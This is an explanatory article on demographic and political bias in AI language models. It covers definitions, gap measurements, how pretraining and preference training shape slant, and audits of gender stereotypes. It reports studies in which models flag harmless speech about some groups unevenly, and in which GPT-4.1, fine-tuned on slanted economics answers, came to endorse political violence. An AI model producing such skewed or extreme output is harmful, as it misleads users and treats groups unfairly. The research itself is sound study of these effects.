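# Demographic and political bias in AI systems: stereotypes, gender disparities, political slant and conspiracy content

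## What counts as bias in an AI system?

Algorithmic bias occurs when a system's outputs systematically depart from a stated norm in a way that unfairly favours or harms people because of their sex, race, religion, political camp or other group. Amazon, for instance, scrapped a recruiting program that systematically marked down women's CVs, and a program could mark down the CVs of conservatives or socialists in the same way. Such systems often hurt already disadvantaged people, though AlgorithmWatch's lay guide *What is algorithmic discrimination?* adds that they can in principle hurt anyone.

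### How developers make a language model

Much of the current debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build them in stages, and each stage could introduce or remove bias.

Developers first pretrain a model on text gathered largely from the web, often trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The filters they use to remove hate speech from this text can also remove harmless text in African American English, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026). During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token actually comes next. In symbols, they maximise the sum of log P(next token | preceding tokens) over the whole collection. The result is a base model,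 which continues a text plausibly but makes a poor assistant.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls everything after pretraining "post-training". Developers usually begin it by training the model on good examples of instructions and responses. Preference training follows, and every variant of it relies on somebody's decision about what makes an answer better. In the classic form, described in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, people compare and rank answers. Developers use thousands of these rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model towards answers that score well on the reward model, but limit how far it changes, because too large a change would damage its command of language. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on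 the comparisons. Others, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, use a stronger model instead of people to rate answers, or write a list of principles (a "constitution") for the model to follow.

The last layer is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's conversation. It involves no training, but it can change a model's behaviour a good deal. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, tests its models with 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally good. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% with no added instructions and 95.7% on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt applies. An audit, meaning an outside test that feeds a system chosen inputs and compares the outputs, therefore always measures a model together with its instructions.

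OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which models follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models, and from users. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The promise does not cover system messages that other companies write for products built on the same models.

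### Bias as departure from a norm

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in an old, neutral sense, to mean "deviation from a standard". The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is the US labour market, where women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the population, so both are statistical biases. Whether either is also a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and how the actual distribution came about. Danks and London think the aerospace figure is more suspicious, because women have a history of being excluded from work and men do not. But they allow that something objectionable may keep men out of speech pathology, and say that we cannot judge either case from the numbers alone.

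Standards can also conflict. A designer who believes the present allocation of health care is unjust might deliberately train an allocation program on data that differ from the present population, making the program statistically biased so that it will be morally unbiased. Similarly, if a trait that the law forbids employers to consider helps to predict performance, a program that complies with the law will predict less well than one that uses the trait. In such cases, no version of the program is unbiased by every standard, which is why Danks and London call the bare accusation of bias uninformative.

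The philosopher Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, builds on their account but counts a departure from a norm as algorithmic bias only if it unfairly privileges one kind of person or group over another on the basis of social identity. This is closer to what people mean when they complain of bias, but it requires them to say what fairness would require. Until they do, they have only identified a disparity, which is a measured difference in outputs between groups that may or may not be unfair.

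One attempt to make the step from disparity to unfairness more exact comes from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). Write D for the gap between two groups on some quantity. Take a hiring program, and let f be how well applicants would really do the job, g the supervisors' ratings that the employer uses as a stand-in, r the limited set of facts that a CV records, h the best prediction anyone could make from those facts, and t the prediction that the trained program makes. Then

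D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

The brackets hold the bias due to the choice of outcome, the choice of inputs and the training procedure, in that order. The remaining term, D(f), is the structural disadvantage of one group relative to the other, which exists before anyone builds a program. The equation is true by arithmetic, since the terms on the right cancel to leave the left-hand side, so it cannot show that a given gap is unfair. Employers also seldom observe f. The equation does separate two complaints that call for different remedies. Designers can address a gap that comes from the brackets by redesigning the program, but a perfect program would still reproduce a gap that comes from D(f), and the dispute is then about whether it should.

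Researchers have often studied bias without explaining why it is harmful. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found no apparent normative concern behind 32% of them. Many of those papers were concerned only with system performance. Even papers with a clear motive often did not explain who is harmed or how.

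### Four problems under one name

The classic division is between representational and allocational harm. Blodgett and colleagues define representational harm as a system showing some social groups in a less favourable light than others, demeaning them, or failing to recognise that they exist. A chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman may cause this kind of harm. Allocational harm happens when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups, for example by scoring a woman's CV lower than a man's identical one.

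A portrayal can be harmful without being insulting. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define stereotyping as language that treats members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats some trait as a mark of genuine membership. The trait can be bad, neutral or flattering. Examples include the "model minority" image of a hard-working ethnic group and praise of women that presumes they need protection. An audit that only counted hostile adjectives would miss both. Corvi and colleagues also separate what a system does from the effects of its output, so people can agree that a sentence is a stereotype but disagree about how much damage it does.

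*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls allocational bias "a direct consequence" of representational bias, and adds worse service for some groups as a further kind of harm. Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers and found that 21% cited allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many papers pointed to stereotypes in a model and speculated about the effect on CV screening. The link is plausible, but it is an empirical claim, since a model could in principle write stereotyped stories and score CVs evenly, or do the reverse. Blodgett and colleagues would count demeaning portrayal as a harm in its own right, even if it had no effect on allocation.

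Political slant is a separate kind of bias. It is one-sidedness in a text, through emphasis, omission, wording or stated opinion. An essay on the minimum wage that describes only the jobs lost, or only the pay gained, can be accurate in every sentence and still be slanted. A text can be slanted without stereotyping anyone or leading to anyone being refused something.

False content, such as the claim that the moon landings were staged in a studio, is a failure of accuracy, whichever political side favors it. Content can be both false and politically slanted, since many conspiracy theories have a political side. But a model is not slanted because it rejects a false belief popular with one party's voters, even if it looks slanted in a crude count of how often it agrees with each party. In Anthropic's own tests, even-handedness and accuracy changed separately. Between Claude Sonnet 5 and its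 successor Sonnet 5.5, the even-handedness score without a system prompt rose from 86.2% to 97.9%. On factual questions in 41 subjects, Anthropic found that the newer model gave more right answers and also slightly more wrong ones, because it declined to answer less often.

### Measuring a gap

Two measurements recur throughout research on bias. The simpler comes from a paired test, which changes one feature of an input, such as a name or a party, and holds everything else fixed. If f(x, A) is the system's score for input x when it mentions group A, then over n inputs

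paired gap = (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ, A) − f(xᵢ, B)]

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a toxic-comment filter that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely, a gap of 96 points. The paper averages the size of such gaps and ignores their direction. Averaging the signed gaps shows which group is treated worse, but the result can be zero when a system favours group A in half the sentences and group B in the other half, so both measures are useful.

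The other measurement compares mistakes. For a moderation filter,

false-flag gap = P(flagged | harmless, A) − P(flagged | harmless, B)

and, for the opposite mistake,

miss gap = P(not flagged | hateful, A) − P(not flagged | hateful, B)

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures over-moderation, which silences legitimate speech, and under-moderation, which leaves people exposed to abuse.

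Each measurement depends on a judgement or assumption that doesn't come from the data. To calculate error rates, somebody has to decide which posts are harmless, and that decision can also be biased. Blodgett and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters who had been told about dialect differences were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African American English as offensive. A paired test needs no such labels, but it assumes that the two versions deserve the same score, which is not always true. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a filter that scored them equally would get one of them wrong.

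The two measurements can also disagree. In an invented example, northerners and southerners share a forum. Northerners greet their friends with a word that everyone else uses only as an insult, and the forum's filter has learned from examples of abuse to treat the word as a bad sign. An auditor writes 500 sentences like "The northerners next door had a party", swaps in "southerners", and finds that the scores are identical. Adding the word to both versions raises both scores by the same amount, so the paired gap is still zero.

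Suppose each group writes 10,000 harmless posts. The word occurs in 2,000 of the northerners' posts and 200 of the southerners'. The filter flags half of the harmless posts that contain the word and 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,000 + 80 = 1,080 of the northerners' posts, or 10.8%, and 100 + 98 = 198 of the southerners', or about 2%. The false-flag gap is 8.8 percentage points, even though the name of the group has no effect on what the filter flags.

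The filter is not biased by the norm that the same words should get the same treatment, but it plainly is by the norm that people who say nothing wrong should run the same risk of removal. The tests disagree partly because "group" means the people a sentence is about in the first and the people who write it in the second. The reverse result is also possible. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can have equal error rates on the sentences in its data and still fail when someone swaps the names in them.

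Something similar happens with real models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current models on HateCheck, a published suite of hateful and harmless sentences. The suite includes 421 templates that are worded identically for seven groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. On the identical templates, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points above the average of the other six groups. Eight of the model's 13 wrong flags were on reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes only for some groups. For missed hate, gaps still appeared when the wording was identical. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often.

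Wang and Song attribute the false-flag disparity to the composition of the benchmark. That is right if the question is whether the group's name changes the verdict. But a person whose reclaimed slur is removed from a forum is still affected, and Wang and Song acknowledge that the flags over-police speech within the group. The raw 10.4% also depends on how many slurs the suite's designers included, so it does not estimate what happens to Black users' posts on a real platform.

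### Algorithmic political bias

Peters extends the idea of unfair treatment to politics. Peters defines algorithmic political bias as occurring when a system's output tends to violate a moral or social norm and so unfairly privileges or discriminates against a person, group or piece of content because of political orientation. Peters takes no side between left and right, and holds that both have equal reason to worry about this bias.

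Peters then sets aside two kinds of case that many people would think of first, because it is disputed whether they should meet a norm of impartiality. The first is personalised feeds. A website that shows users more of what they have already viewed may end up selecting content by political orientation, which is a departure from impartial processing if that is the norm, but it is debatable whether feeds have to be impartial. The second is filtering to enforce a policy, as when a platform removes Nazi content. Peters says this need not be objectionable, though it can also betray users who legitimately expected neutrality, and it is hard to tell which cases do. He does not claim that either practice is harmless, but setting them aside excludes much of the public dispute over social media.

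He limits political bias to predictions and decisions about people that depend on their politics where politics should be irrelevant. For example, fewer than 18% of US professors are Marxists, so a program that uses CVs to sort people into academics and non-academics, and picks up political cues from them, would have few Marxist academics to learn from. It would misclassify them more often, which would appear as a gap in error rates. In a second example, a conservative applies to run an AI company in Silicon Valley, where conservatives are scarce, and a hiring program trained on past appointments scores the application below that of an equally qualified rival. A paired test would detect this difference in scores.

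An obvious objection is that people choose their politics and do not choose their sex or race. Peters replies that political orientation seems to be partly biological, and that gender and racial identity may sometimes be a matter of choice. The reply is not needed to defend these two examples, since the norm in them is relevance to the task. A party that is hiring a campaign manager may reasonably ask about an applicant's politics, and a university that is hiring a chemist may not, however the chemist came by them. (Social norms against political bias are weaker than those against sexism or racism, a difference that matters a great deal to Peters's wider argument.)

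Relevance to the task is a less useful test when a chatbot writes a warmer essay about one party than about the other. Peters's definition covers content as well as people, but both of his cases are about sorting people, and writing an essay doesn't involve that. Calling the essay biased requires a norm for political writing, and people on the left and right do not agree on one.

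## How do stereotypes and political leanings get into a model?

A program that sorts job applications gets most of its bias from its training records. A chatbot can acquire bias in more ways, because developers train it further after pretraining and then run it with a system prompt. Researchers still disagree about which stage contributes most to a model's political lean.

### Labels, samples and accurate records

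Peters describes three ways in which data can bias a program, one of which is unfair labelling. Somebody has to mark past CVs as suitable or unsuitable, and a program that learns from these marks also learns the prejudices behind them. Peters cites an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans read two students' CVs and chose one student for a scholarship. Most chose the student from their own party, even when the other had better grades.

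Even with correct labels, a model can be biased if its training sample is unrepresentative. A diagnostic program that learns from hospitals with mostly rich, white, male patients will probably make more mistakes about everyone else. The Silicon Valley hiring program would have the same problem if it had learned only from firms there, and it could underrate applicants on the radical left as well as conservatives.

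Even accurate, representative data can be a source of bias, because they record an unequal society. Peters imagines a university that uses former students' CVs, grades and later achievements to train a program that awards scholarships. In his example, women and liberals have tended to achieve less, perhaps because of structural disadvantages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals with top grades went on to do well, and that the program funds anyone whose predicted chance is above 50%. It would then fund a conservative with top grades but not a liberal with the same grades. The data contain no labelling errors and the predictions are right on average, but the program rejects a liberal who may never have suffered the disadvantage that held other liberals back.

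Deleting politics from the data would not solve this, because other facts, such as a degree subject, former job, postcode or hashtag, can act as proxies for it. Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives apply with top grades, and 80% of the liberals but only 20% of the conservatives live in the city. City applicants then have a 44% chance of doing well (0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60%), and rural applicants have a 56% chance. A program that uses only grades and postcodes rejects everyone from the city, which means 80% of the liberals and 20% of the conservatives. The gap is smaller than before, but an auditor checking the inputs would not find politics among them.

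### The slant of pretraining text

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) dispute the usual view that language models get their biases from their training text. To explain how that view accounts for stereotypes, they cite a 2017 study by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, which found that systems learn gender and racial associations from statistical patterns in ordinary text.

In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the free-market Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2023) suggested that news media, universities and social media platforms dominate the training text, and that most professionals who work in them are on the left. Rozado inferred the text's political slant from who writes it and did not measure the text itself.

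In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training data of three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia), most of it scraped from the web, and used two other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one, depending on the collection. OLMo 3's post-training data had less political content but higher left-to-right ratios, at about 6.3 to one in the example conversations and 4.5 to one in the preference data. The true imbalance may be larger, because in validation the classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

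Ceron and colleagues then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and compared their answers with the documents on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The average correlation was high, at 0.88, but each correlation is based on only eight points, and Pythia's (0.66) was not statistically significant. The pretraining collections' stances also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model should match a collection it was not trained on almost as well as its own. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, these results do not show that changing the data would change the model, although Feng and colleagues had reported in 2023 that slant in pretraining text carries over into later behaviour.

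### Who the raters are and what they reward

The best-documented raters worked on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. The published results do not cover their politics. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and usually only one of them judged each comparison.

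OpenAI told its labelers to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Its evaluation instructions defined harmlessness to include not using biased language against a group, and truthfulness to include not promoting conspiracies.

Later developers have disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies choose values for their models, found no further information about raters for GPT-4 or the work that followed it. A review, *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023), found that most projects employed fewer than 100 people, and that in one dataset 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback.

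In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from US opinion polls to nine models. They scored how closely each model's spread of answers matched that of various groups, with 1 as a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, scored lower with both groups, and the drop was larger for conservatives (to 0.683) than for liberals (to 0.721). OpenAI's tuned models best matched liberal, well-educated and well-off groups, a profile that partly fits the InstructGPT raters. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated answers for its commercial models.

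The mathematics of preference training helps to explain how a mild preference among raters can have a large effect. In theory, training gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

P_new(y | x) = P_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here r is the reward model's score, β sets how much the scores count, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For two answers a and b, the odds of a over b are the base model's odds multiplied by exp(β(r_a − r_b)). If the reward model scores them equally, the base model's lean doesn't change. If the base model was evenly split, the odds become 2.7 to one when β(r_a − r_b) is 1, and 20 to one when it is 3. In an extreme case, text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas even people in the same party disagree with each other.

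Reward models also have biases that don't come from the raters, because developers usually build them from language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. This is not a difference between left and right, but it is evidence against treating a reward model as a neutral record of what raters prefer.

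*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on poll questions and found that their preferences best matched the opinions of people from the American South with less formal education. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that rating simply transmits the opinions of educated liberals. Elle also gave the models questions designed to expose stereotypes, such as whether a Christian man or a Muslim man probably planted a bomb when the text does not settle it. Some reward models systematically favoured stereotyped answers, though the stereotypes varied by model.

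A model's political lean may come from both pretraining and the training that follows. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already took the same side as the finished model on each issue, only more weakly. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) classified 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than untuned ones. These findings are compatible. Base models answer opinion questions erratically, so a lean present in the pretraining text may become visible only after tuning, and tuning can add to it.

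### Training for truth

Ordinary preference data reward several qualities at once, so a political lean could come from any of them. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to isolate the effect of truthfulness. They first had three existing reward models score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, which GPT-3.5 had written to match in topic and, as far as possible, in style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

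They then trained new reward models, built on three sizes of the Pythia base model, to prefer true statements to false ones. The training used four datasets: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious facts and falsehoods. Left-leaning statements scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

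One explanation is that some political slant remained in the datasets. Fulay and colleagues looked for political content, found it in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether style could explain the lean. If words like "not" were common in both false and right-leaning statements, a model might score right-leaning statements lower because of their wording. They trained a crude model that saw only short runs of words, and it reproduced the lean on the dataset of obvious facts but not on the other three.

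The rival explanation is that some facts are politically disputed, so a model that learns to prefer truth will side with whichever party accepts them. Hagendorff (2025) interprets the result this way in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, giving climate change and vaccines as examples. The breakdown by topic only partly fits this explanation. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, the truth-trained models' leftward tilt was about three and a half times as large on labour unions as on climate change, even though no scientific consensus settles whether unions are a good thing. On the death penalty and taxation, the models favoured the right.

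The left lean may also have come from the base models. Pythia learned from a collection in which Ceron and colleagues counted 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A useful control would be to train the same base models to reward something unrelated to truth, such as correct spelling, and see whether they also lean left. Fulay and colleagues did not do this and leave the cause open.

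### How little it takes to move a model

In 2023 Rozado created RightWingGPT by fine-tuning (further training) a close relative of ChatGPT to be right-wing. The training set contained 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers, some inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. Rozado enlarged the set by using another model to rephrase the questions. The computing cost less than $300. RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests that Rozado had not used in training. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that a shift needs even fewer examples, two to three dozen.

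Training a model on slanted answers about one subject can shift its views on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics alone, slanted to the right or to the left. The answers were factually defensible and passed a moderation filter, but the model's views shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Putting the same examples in a prompt showed which way the model would move, but training moved it further, to the point of endorsing political violence or a link between race and IQ. Its score on a standard mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a developer who checked only its abilities would have missed the shift.

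Fine-tuning can shift a model's political views in directions that are hard to foresee. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of an Alibaba model, one trained to like teams from the US coasts and the other to like teams from the South. The researchers expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Instead, both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model almost always gave 9, and both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave 5. According to *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), even fine-tuning for routine language tasks such as summarising text can change a model's scores on political tests. A company that adapts a model for customer service could therefore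 change the model's political leanings unintentionally.

### Changing behaviour without training

A system prompt affects a model's output without training because it is part of the text that the model continues. An instruction to answer as a conservative columnist makes the model more likely to produce the sort of sentences that conservative columnists write. Removing the instruction removes the effect, so mistakes in a prompt are easy to correct, but they are also easy to make. Some of the worst public failures of xAI's chatbot Grok followed changes to its instructions.

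How far a persona shifts a model's political leaning depends on the model and the direction of the shift. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), right-authoritarian personas moved every model tested towards the right-authoritarian corner of the Political Compass. Left-libertarian personas made all of them more libertarian, but some of the smaller models did not move consistently left on economics. Santurkar and colleagues tried the harder task of matching the whole spread of a group's opinions. Telling a model to answer as a member of the group usually improved the match a little, but the model still represented some groups much better than others.

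The language of a prompt can affect a model's political answers even when the prompt contains no political instruction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found that the models gave the most left-libertarian answers in English.

### Explanations for a left lean

Most audits place most models left of centre. The explanations on offer differ a good deal in how well anyone has tested them.

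The most charitable explanation is that models follow expert consensus, which sometimes favours the left. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*. From 10,490 findings in leading economics and finance journals, they selected those on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. The published result agreed with one side in 878 of these, 507 for intervention and 371 for the market. They asked 20 models to predict the results. Seventeen were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention, and average accuracy was 70.3% on those findings and 59.8% on findings that favoured the market. Matching the questions for difficulty hardly reduced the gap.

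This looks like proof that the models depart from the evidence, but I think it is weaker than it looks.

Because 58% of such findings favour intervention, a model that guessed in that proportion when unsure would also do better on those findings. Its mistakes would fall about equally in both directions, so the direction of the mistakes is a better test. Among commercial models, mistakes towards intervention exceeded mistakes towards the market by only 2.3% of all mistakes, and among open models by 7.3%. Two Claude models were slightly more accurate on the market side. On these questions, the models follow the literature fairly closely, with a modest extra tilt in the open ones. Consensus cannot explain a lean on questions of value such as abortion, where there is no finding to follow.

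A second explanation is that models learn from text from around the world, and views that are moderate elsewhere can look left-wing in the United States. Public health care, for example, has broad support among British and Canadian conservatives. This explanation is mostly conjecture. If foreign-language text were the main cause, models should lean further left in other languages than in English, but in the multilingual tests they leaned further left in English. Much English text also comes from outside the United States, however, so foreign views could still be part of the cause.

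Hagendorff argues that a left lean is inevitable in AI assistants because developers train them to be harmless and honest, and these aims overlap heavily with left-wing values. Developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives tend to stress more, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. His argument is conceptual, and he does not test it with an experiment. Much of it also depends on what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion believe that they are preventing harm too, so a rule against harm does not settle their dispute with their critics. Tuning also does not always move a model to the left. Santurkar and colleagues found that a tuned model from the company AI21 still matched the opinions of similar groups of people to those the base models matched.

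A related conjecture is that training a model against hate speech also pushes it away from ordinary conservative positions, because hate speech appears online alongside those positions more often than alongside ordinary liberal ones. The experiments by Graham and colleagues make this kind of spillover plausible but did not test this case.

Finally, developers may pass on their own views. One documented route is through the people who rate a model's answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions, answered their questions about difficult cases and selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' own judgments. Political slant also differs between companies' models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found xAI's Grok models the most conservative on average, and xAI has promoted Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative.

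In the closest thing to a test, which concerns countries rather than parties, Bladon and Bent gave seven pairs of base and finished models short accounts of international disputes and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven pairs had shifted towards the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly even odds to about 18 to one in China's favour, but it was the only Chinese model to end up clearly pro-China. A shift in six of seven pairs could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that took the size of the shifts into account gave p = 0.032. Although the paper's title suggests otherwise, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the people involved in post-training from that of the data, so we can't tell whether the shift came from raters, written policies or example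 answers.

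## How do models portray women, men and minorities?

Early language models stereotyped people openly. In 2024 UNESCO published an analysis of text from GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. UNESCO found that the models linked women with home, family, children and marriage, and men with business, executives, income and careers, according to *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how models divide parental duties. Audits of later models have found subtler patterns, which often show up only when auditors compare thousands of outputs.

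### Younger women and older men

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studied online media, which models learn from. Across occupations and social roles, women were younger than men in a collection of almost 1.4 million pictures and videos, which the researchers drew from YouTube, Flickr, IMDb, Google and Wikipedia. US census data show no such gap in the workforce. In sales, for example, working women were older than working men in every census year checked, but in Google Images the men were older. The comparison is coarse because the relevant census figures exist only for whole industries. Nine language models trained on web text also associated men with older age. The more strongly GPT-2 Large associated a social category with men, the more strongly it associated that category with older age, with a correlation of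 0.87.

In one experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's names that researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the model made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger than those with men's names and gave them 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. The choice of names does not explain this, since a similar age gap appeared when the model made up the applicant's name and sex itself.

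The same model also scored the résumés out of 100. Scores rose with age, by 0.04 points more per year for men than for women. Over thirty years that comes to 1.2 points, which would matter only to an employer choosing between applicants with nearly equal scores. Young women scored higher than young men, but older women scored lower than older men.

People make similar associations. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Participants who had just searched for and uploaded a picture of a woman in the job gave estimates 5.5 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man.

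### Summaries of care records

A model can summarise the same care needs differently for women and men. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took London social workers' notes on 617 older people, used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with the sex changed, and had four models summarise both versions. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between women and men. Google's Gemma, another open model from 2024, used words about physical health 5% more often for men and words about mental health 8% more often. It used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman, whose record was otherwise identical, had "health complications".

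Gemma mostly left information out of the women's summaries rather than adding it to the men's. Rickman checked nearly 30,000 summaries from the four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses.

Gemma's summaries were also more negative about men, so an auditor who measured only tone would conclude that the model was biased against them. Rickman thinks women are the ones at risk, because councils allocate care according to need and a summary that plays down a woman's needs could lead to her getting less help. That is the better interpretation for care records, but the same pattern would hurt men in job references, where blunt remarks about a person's limitations do damage. Rickman did not test whether care workers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

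### Sex and personality in four languages

Most audits have no standard for judging when a difference between the sexes is too large. Choi, Ahn and colleagues tried to set one in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) by comparing models with people. They told six models to act as a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A", and told them only the candidate's sex. Each model then rated the candidate on the 100 statements of the HEXACO personality questionnaire, 400 times for each sex in each of four languages.

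The main results concern emotionality, a trait that covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Choi and colleagues measured the gap between the sexes with Cohen's d:

d = (average for women − average for men) / average standard deviation of the two groups

When people fill in the questionnaire about themselves, women score higher than men on average, with a d of 0.98 in the United States and 0.41 in South Korea. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man about 61% of the time at a d of 0.41 and about 93% of the time at a d of 2.04.

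| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rating themselves | 0.98 (US) | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

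The three American models exceeded the human figure in every case except Gemini in English, and Claude in Korean exceeded it fivefold. The Asian models were mostly far below it. Syn-Pro came close to the Japanese figure overall, but only because it exaggerated the difference in sentimentality and understated the differences in fearfulness and anxiety, and these errors offset each other.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures come from people describing themselves, while the models' figures come from ratings of an anonymous stranger. The standard deviations also measure different things, because the human one reflects how much people differ from each other and the models' one reflects how much a single model's answers vary from run to run. Since d is the gap between women and men divided by the standard deviation, a consistent model can look more biased than an erratic one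 with the same gap. If a model rates women 0.2 points higher than men on a five-point scale, d is 0.4 when its answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, but five times as large when they have a standard deviation of 0.1. "Five times the Korean baseline" is therefore a shaky figure. The direction of the result is more secure, since all three American models rated women as clearly more emotional in all four languages when given only the person's sex.

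### Why models reject a stereotype and still apply it

Models usually reject a stereotype when asked about it directly. GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". On questions that invited it to blame someone without enough evidence, it correctly declined to do so 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested for stereotypes indirectly in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

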